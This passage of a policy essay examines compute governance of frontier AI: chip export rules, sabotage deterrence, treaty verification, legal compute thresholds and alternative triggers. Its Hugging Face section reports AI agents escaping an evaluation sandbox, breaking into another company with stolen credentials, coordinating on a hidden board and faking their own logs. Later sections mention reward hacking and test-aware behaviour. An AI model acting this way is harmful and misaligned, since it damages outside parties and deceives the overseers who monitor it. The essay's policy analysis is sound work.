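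Early reports suggest that the rule matters. Unnamed people familiar with the companies told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. American companies' defences against distillation had already delayed it, and the chip rule could push it into 2027. Data centres in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gives an even bleaker account of the companies' prospects.

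These are forecasts from people with an interest in the outcome, made within days of the rule taking effect. The delay they describe would also last only until better methods make up for the missing chips. If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold cut in compute delays a developer by about two years when *g* is 3 and one year when it is 10. This assumes that the developer keeps up with the best methods, and scarcity gives it a strong reason to try. In the same week as the reports of its delay, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

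Ansari adds the more basic limitation that export controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do so. They also apply only to hardware. The government had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce an American control on exporting the parameters of some advanced models, and the November rule formally repealed it.

### Threatening to wreck the run

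A state that cannot cut off a rival's chips might threaten to disable them. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a version of this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under their proposal, if one state tries to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage deters states from trying.

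Under this proposal, a rival would begin by spying, then covertly interfere with the training run, then use cyberattacks against the power supply or cooling, and bomb the data centre only as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this standoff already exists because large data centres are exposed targets. They want governments to make it more stable by spelling out which acts would provoke which response and by building data centres away from cities.

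Sabotage depends more than any other form of leverage on AI's need for huge amounts of computing power, because a site drawing hundreds of megawatts is an excellent target. If Byrnes is right that ten or so H100s will eventually be enough, saboteurs will have no site worth attacking.

Critics doubt that the threat would work even against today's data centres. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot reliably tell how close a rival is to a decisive advance, so they may act too late or attack over a false alarm. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate for an unmistakable attack, whereas here it would have to strike first, based on a judgement about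 what a rival's computers might produce.

Sabotage may also achieve less than it seems to. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a state that lost a cluster halfway through a run could continue from the last copy if it had a second site. Some likely targets also belong to countries with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 without starting a war, but neither country could retaliate as China or the United States could. Covert interference is more plausible than bombing, and would probably delay a run by weeks or months.

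Barnett thinks any lasting restraint needs credible deterrence, and concedes that leaders may be unwilling to threaten force. But he reasonably argues that leaders frightened enough to limit their own country's AI would probably be frightened enough to act against another country's. Such threats are therefore more believable as a last resort for enforcing an agreement both sides have accepted than as a substitute for one.

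### The terms of an agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted the most detailed agreement of this kind. It limits training, clusters and research, and the political arrangements around those limits are meant to provide the control that monitoring alone does not.

The United States and China would lead the agreement's governing council, which could admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues think the agreement needs both countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two paused together without enforcing the limits elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join, either to gain access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses or because of sanctions.

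Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because nobody yet has a remote verification method that two hostile states would both trust. They would also check that any permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check the research ban but does not settle exactly which research the ban should cover.

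Scher and colleagues say that methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones. A country could announce that it was leaving the agreement, as North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. For that case, they rely on export controls, then diplomacy and sanctions, and finally whatever means members have for disrupting the country's AI project.

The draft's weak point is how quickly a country could act after leaving. Existing data centres could keep running existing models, so a country that expelled the inspectors would already have working chips. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. North Korea took almost four years to test a nuclear bomb after expelling inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories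 that make them. They chose milder restrictions to keep the benefits of current AI, and trust that strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would be enough.

They also accept that the political will does not exist, so they propose building up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control usually has. Even if the draft works, it means giving up useful future systems and America's lead, and inspectors might learn secrets. A government would have to be very worried about superintelligence, as they are, to sign it.

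### Six ways for states to check each other

Defenders of compute governance reasonably reply that states will not limit themselves unless they can confirm that their rivals are doing the same, so a way to see training runs has to come before an agreement to restrict them. Mauricio Baker and colleagues make this case in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drawing on 18 expert interviews. A state that restrains itself alone can end up weaker without being much safer, if the danger comes from a model that someone else trains.

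They divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of large clusters are what the owner says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Six layers of checks could each cover both:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The chip records traces of its work for confidential analysis | Rivals may not trust the manufacturer |
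| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides read the traffic between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters estimate total computing, and trusted machines repeat part of the declared work | Somebody has to build and install the sensors and machines |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations and receive protection | Insiders may be few and loyal |
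| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

This approach is attractive because its layers are redundant. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer had an even chance of catching a violation and that they worked independently. All six would miss it only once in 64 times. But the layers that use chips and sensors can probably be defeated until engineers make substantial progress, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Without those layers, only the three that rely on people remain, and on the same assumptions they would together miss one violation in eight. These three are also not really independent, because a small and loyal team weakens all of them at once.

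The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. It would suit an agreement about frontier runs but would help little with the two-site run that could reach 10^24 FLOP. Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use. This standard makes the engineering easier, but it depends on governments responding to the evidence.

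Visibility can also strengthen states' existing leverage. The United States now restricts chips by country, which blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that if sellers could confirm what a buyer was doing, governments could replace some of these bans with conditions on use. Buyers would then have something to lose by cheating, and Nvidia would have more customers.

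The reply has some historical support. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. Baker and colleagues add that frightening events such as the Cuban missile crisis have sometimes led rivals to cooperate quickly. Verification cannot create the wish to cooperate, and the objection is right on that point. But if that wish appears suddenly after an accident or attack, governments can act on it only with tools already built and tested, and some of those tools are years away.

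### Diplomacy in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about advanced AI, but neither has announced a limit on training. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

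The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum safety standards and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, a complaint Udinmwen also makes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

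Trump's general position is a larger obstacle than the missing details. At the same gathering he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's call commits China to little without an offer to admit inspectors. Still, any exchange of information about data centres would have to start with talks between the two governments, and Barnett recommends such exchanges as a first step.

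On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

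Governments would learn more about AI development from independent checks and incident reports. The compact's published aims include no cap on training compute, no register of chips and no penalty for countries that ignore the aims, so for now it would improve visibility much more than control. Burnham will host the G20 summit in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling about tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 10^25 by then.

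## What compute thresholds in law have caught and missed

Several governments already attach legal duties to training runs above a certain size. Most of these duties are to report and test, so they are weak evidence about whether a prohibition would work. But they provide practical evidence about whether the size of a run is a good way to choose which models to examine.

### The thresholds and their duties

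| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Publish transparency reports and, for large companies, a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
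| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Large companies publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Modelled on California's law | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits of large companies from 2028 |

President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 training operations that American states still use. It also required owners to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order before any developer had publicly released a model that clearly exceeded 10^26 operations. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which both probably did, came out the following month. OpenAI must have done much of GPT-4.5's training while the order was in force, so officials may have received reports that the public never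 saw.

In January 2025 the Biden administration used the 10^26 threshold again in its AI Diffusion Framework to define the "controlled models" whose parameters it wanted to keep from some countries. The Trump administration declined to enforce this export control and has now repealed it.

California's law has two tiers. Any company that trains a model above the threshold must publish a report on the model's abilities, uses and limitations before releasing it, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a safety framework. The law firm O'Melveny notes that these companies must regularly send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and that violations can cost up to $1 million each.

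### How the laws count, and who can change them

SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. This matters because reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the total. Like the executive order, SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by switching number formats.

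The EU counts all the compute a developer uses to improve a model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. If a company uses a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, that compute counts towards the smaller model's total. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have a lower count there.

The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without new legislation, and the AI Act lists better algorithms as a reason for doing so. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The EU therefore comes closest to using compute as Heim and Koessler recommend, as a first filter that regulators can override based on other evidence.

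California's lawmakers considered a similar power in an earlier version of SB 53, which would have let the state's attorney general adjust some of the bill's definitions by regulation. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), the bill's supporters removed this power to satisfy opponents and also excluded models below the compute threshold. They raised the revenue test for large companies from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

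Changing the compute threshold in *California SB 53* (2025) takes a new law. The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes in an annual report. The legislature expected to need a new law, and it acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute thresholds and used cost as a second test. A fine-tuned version of a large model would have been covered only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047.

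### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated set of machines with no internet access, whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

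KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face stopped it and announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. METR later investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a hidden message board, and 700 joined the attack.

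California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He meant the threshold for how serious a reportable incident must be, not the threshold of 10^26 operations that defines a frontier model.

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm, such as an injury, more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in caused nothing like that. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, and it has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine each of them:

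| Condition | Whether the break-in met it |
|---|---|
| The model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring | Arguable in July, and more likely after METR's findings |
| It did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour | Arguably yes, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and not escape |
| The way it did so showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Doubtful, because the damage was small and nobody was hurt |

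Arnold and Llerena wrote before METR reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are strong evidence for the first condition. The second condition is less of an obstacle than some reports suggest, because the law excludes only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour. KQED, for example, states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The third condition is the hardest to meet. A company would have to judge for itself whether its accident had revealed a risk of catastrophe, and Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to answer that question.

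A compute threshold is supposed to select models for closer attention, but this law did not require the developer to tell officials when one of those models broke into another company. The incident is therefore not evidence that 10^26 is the wrong threshold. No official has suggested that OpenAI's models were too small for the law, and a lower threshold would not have required a report either. The laws in New York and Illinois would not have required one, because they define critical incidents in the same words.

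Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. That bill defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But the behaviour still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection. SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and a way to shut models down might have made more difference.

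OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for attempts to get past another company's security and reach its confidential data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). That would fix the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but only for models above the compute threshold.

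### California's review

Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws and published its results on 18 November. The main recommendations do not change the 10^26 threshold. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review proposes that the state set baseline safety standards, which companies now largely write for themselves, and that independent testers check models during training as well as before release. It would also require more kinds of incident to be reported, and would let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

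These proposals would change what happens to a model once the law covers it. The governor's announcement promises standards for "all AI developers", which would make the compute threshold less important if lawmakers took the phrase literally, though they may not. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions California still has to make.

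Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations after taking office in January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Members of Congress have also outlined two bills, the FRONTIER Act, which would set a national minimum for AI rules, and the SAFE AI Act.

### Frontier models below the threshold

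On 4 December, about two weeks after California published its review, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, had used less compute than the 10^26 threshold, in many cases far less. This is the strongest evidence yet that the threshold is too high. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms.

SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it has trained a single model above the threshold, but most of its rules apply only to models above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore release a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, without publishing the transparency report required for larger ones. It also would not have to report an incident involving that model under SB 53, even if someone died. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but the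 law would not require a less willing company to do so for a model of that size.

McCandlish did not give figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot tell which ones were below the threshold or by how much. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 probably covers many of them. But if "far less" than 10^26 means less than 10^25, some of the world's best models may have used too little training compute for even the EU to presume that they pose systemic risk.

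Algorithmic progress makes this result unsurprising. The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability has since fallen threefold a year, a model trained just below the threshold in December 2026 could match one that would have taken about 3 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 methods. If it has fallen tenfold a year, the equivalent is more than 10^29 FLOP. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured progress by training models this large with old methods. But a threshold left unchanged for three years allows much more capable models through at the end than at the start.

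The laws also miss models that were never close to the frontier. When Trump revoked the executive order, the United States lost its separate threshold for models trained on biological sequences, and California's SB 53 did not replace it. A protein model trained with 10^23 operations would need a thousand times as much training compute to come under SB 53.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supports a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish's disclosure is the main argument for it. If companies can build leading models with less than 10^26 FLOP, a law with that threshold will miss some of the systems it was written for. The lower threshold would also match the EU's, which developers that sell in Europe already have to track.

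David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that the threshold would burden smaller firms and independent developers with rules meant for the most advanced systems. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily, so the rules might protect them from competition. Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, which would make the proposed threshold a hundred times too low.

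That comparison works only if nearly all the leading models were trained with close to 10^27 operations. According to McCandlish, some used less than a tenth of that, and a threshold has to cover these more efficient models too.

Sacks's concern about cost is more persuasive. A well-funded start-up could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million, but a lone developer probably could not. The lower threshold would also cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, a little more than twice as many as the 45 to 148 that will have exceeded 10^26. The forecast, from April 2025, assumes that the largest runs keep growing, so it may overstate both numbers if developers continue to get more from smaller runs.

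How much this would hurt small firms depends on the duties. Under California's two tiers, a small company just above 10^25 would have to publish a report about its model, but the safety framework and recurring risk assessments would still apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A federal law that imposed all the duties on every developer above 10^25 would fit Sacks's description much better. Critics who distrust Anthropic's motives have a similar worry. A November statement quoted by Hashim and colleagues accuses the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". A lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's models under the law, but Anthropic could meet the costs more easily than a new rival.

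The AI researcher Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who designed the chip inspections described earlier, have debated whether compute thresholds were a mistake from the start or a protection for small developers. The newsletter Transformer took the second view in 2024, after Newsom's veto, in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which calls thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. A university group can see in advance that its planned run is far below the threshold and therefore exempt. If lawmakers replaced the threshold with a general test of danger, the group might have to pay for an evaluation to show that it was exempt.

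Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies have to use compute efficiently because they have little of it, and that anyone can often copy their improvements for free. It adds that thresholds give large companies a reason to use less compute too, because staying under them avoids scrutiny. The first part of this prediction has held up well, as DeepSeek-R1 showed. There is no sign that Anthropic kept its training runs small to avoid regulation, and smaller runs save money whatever the law requires.

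Both arguments can be right, because a threshold can spare small developers while also missing dangerous models. Lowering it to 10^25 would catch more of those models and put some burden on smaller companies, but better methods would probably cancel out the change within one or two years. The legislature spent most of a year on SB 53, and the law took effect more than three months after Newsom signed it. A new threshold would therefore need an official with the power to change it, but California's lawmakers removed that power.

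## Measures proposed beside the size of the training run

Compute thresholds miss some frontier models because better methods keep reducing the compute that developers need, so researchers and companies have proposed monitoring other things. Many of the proposals come from people who want to "pace" AI, or deliberately delay models above some level of ability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing.

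### Triggers based on the whole company

A company-wide trigger places legal duties on a company based on its revenue or total spending on AI research. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies this way instead of regulating each model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that when AI ability came mainly from larger pretraining runs, regulators could look at companies' chip and energy use to tell which were advancing.

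California's stricter duties already depend partly on a company's revenue, but the company must also have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without doing a run that large, even with no limit on its research. Such a company could earn billions of dollars and never come under the law. Without the compute condition, the law would cover all of its models, including distilled ones and those it uses only internally.

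Total research spending is also harder to reduce than the cost of a single run. By Ostrovsky's figures for the share of research computing spending that goes to final training runs, a developer that pays $140 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP would spend more than $560 million on research computing in total. If better methods make the run cheaper, the developer will probably spend the savings on more experiments, so its total spending may not fall.

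A revenue test would miss start-ups that live on investors' money and state laboratories, which may have no revenue. A spending test would cover the start-ups, but lawmakers would have to define AI research and stop companies from moving it to subsidiaries or contractors. Neither test helps once an ability becomes cheap to develop. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a run that costs $140 million today will cost about $1.4 million in two years. Any threshold low enough to cover an organisation spending that little would also cover a huge number of harmless ones.

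### Auditing how a company divides its chips

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes AI forecasts, proposes tracking how companies use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for companies to report regularly how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and for outside auditors to check the reports. A government, or the companies themselves, could then cap the share used to make AI more capable.

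*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which an AI company logs every job with its chip-hours, chip type and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also identifies the code, the data and any further jobs it started. For a chatbot's reply, the log records the model, the number of tokens and whether the company will later train on the reply.

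The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI classifiers and human staff then sort the jobs, counting work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities research. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not class as capabilities research. An outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, as false financial statements do.

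In one example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a cap and 20 percent with one, while serving customers takes 51 percent under the cap. The cap would cut the compute available for capabilities research by a factor of 3.3, but it wouldn't rule out a large training run. If the company had as much compute as Colossus 2, 20 percent would be equivalent to 300,000 H100s, which could complete 10^26 FLOP in about ten days.

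The cap is meant to slow the experiments that lead to better methods, so it is one of the few proposals that could slow algorithmic progress itself, at least in the companies it covers. It would also limit what Lifland calls a "software overhang", a backlog of unused methods that could build up if governments delayed only training runs.

Auditors add up all the company's chip-hours, whether it used them for one job or ten thousand, so the scheme does not depend on any single run being large. But the auditors must be able to count the chips, which means confirming that the logs are accurate and that the company has no other chips, such as ones rented elsewhere. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI needs both checks, even one that only requires safeguards, because a company could do the forbidden work on hidden chips.

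Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of their proposal. They worry most about computing outside the company's records and about staff labelling capabilities research as something else, and they think both could happen without anyone explicitly lying. They estimate that with stronger auditing the error could be about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company with as much computing as Colossus 2 could misreport the equivalent of 90,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. An error that size may be acceptable in a scheme to slow research, but not in one that prohibits large runs.

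Deciding what counts as capabilities research is also difficult. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for today's methods, but if Byrnes is right that a small team could discover a far more efficient learning method, auditors might ignore its experiments.

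A fixed percentage also becomes less strict as a company grows. If its stock of chips triples in a year, 20 percent of the new stock is almost as much as 66 percent of the old one, and better methods get more out of each permitted chip-hour. Lifland and colleagues suggest much tighter limits, such as reserving at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety work, which would leave at most 5 percent for everything else. The government would adjust the percentages after measuring how fast models were improving. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so auditors would not need to judge whether each project was really about safety.

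### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record partly to propose that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's expectation that further transformative abilities will appear when loss on OpenAI's scale falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain measured for the period since February 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, it would reach 0.70 in about 18 months and 0.68 in more than two years.

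Loss summarises broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a model trained that way could fall below a compute threshold but would still be subject to a loss limit. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers loss to compute alone for this reason.

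The limit would need a common scale. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, but one company's software divides the page into 400 tokens and the other's divides it into 500. The second company's loss per token is a fifth lower because the same total error is spread over more tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to a limit than they are. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct. Developers would also have to test their models on the same text, which they do not do now.

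Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for the Claude Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025. It was 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, and 0.225 for its best internal model in November. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it would make a poor limit.

His main objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest case among OpenAI's models, scored here on Anthropic's capability index:

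| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Loss alone would also have shown very little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. This is a decisive objection to using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements.

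Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how quickly the adjustments to the model shrink towards the end of pretraining, or train it on an additional task besides predicting the next token. Either change could raise the measured loss without making the product worse, and customers do not pay for low loss. To get a low score on a broad test of ability, by contrast, a company would have to weaken its product or lie about the result. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily sabotage its results on a particular text.

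Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe, because developers would have a reason to give smaller pretrained models much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in scoring one of them can teach a model to pursue points instead of doing what its users want. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misaligned behaviour was less common in those built on stronger pretrained models. The misaligned behaviour score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

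This evidence is weak because it covers only four models from one company. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it knew it was being watched. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

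### Tests of ability and of AI's role in research

A capability trigger applies when a model can do something dangerous, however much compute went into it. Under the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, developers decide in advance which abilities, such as helping people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons, would be intolerable without safeguards. They then use test results to decide whether to continue developing a model and whether to release it. In one kind of test, novices attempt simulated steps of an attack with and without the model's help, and researchers compare how often they succeed.

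Such tests could identify a dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss, such as a small protein model, a model distilled from a larger one, or a model that reasons for a long time. But the model has to be built first, although developers can get an earlier warning by testing partly trained versions. Testing also has its own risks, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A model may behave differently if it recognises the test, and testers may not think to look for a new ability. They also cannot test a model that its developer has kept secret.

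Kaplan would combine a general capability score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Governments could use the research measure to see that better methods are about to arrive faster, even if no company has started a larger run. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

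One way to act on this measure is to make companies wait before they use a new model for research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait as an experiment. A two-week wait gives evaluators some time to test the model, and a nine-month wait would also slow research considerably. Lifland notes that enforcing any such wait requires auditors to know what all of the company's chips are doing.

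Outsiders need access to unreleased models because these can be well ahead of public ones. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its capability index in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent testers with access similar to an employee's.

Lifland and colleagues propose eventually replacing these separate measures with a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1 percent a month. Companies could then choose the cheapest way to meet the limit, including methods that are less efficient but safer. However, the estimates would be subjective, and the suggested limit is high, since 1 percent a month compounds to about 11 percent a year.

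### How the measures compare

Nearly all the alternatives depend on access to a company the government already knows about. To find an unknown developer, the government would still have to look for chips, money or people.

| Measure | What it measures | When it gives warning | Who can verify it | Effect of more efficient learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used to train one model | Before training | Cloud providers and inspectors, in part | Dangerous models fall below the threshold |
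| Company-wide trigger | Revenue or research spending | Before training | Financial auditors | Large companies stay covered, but more small developers can build dangerous models |
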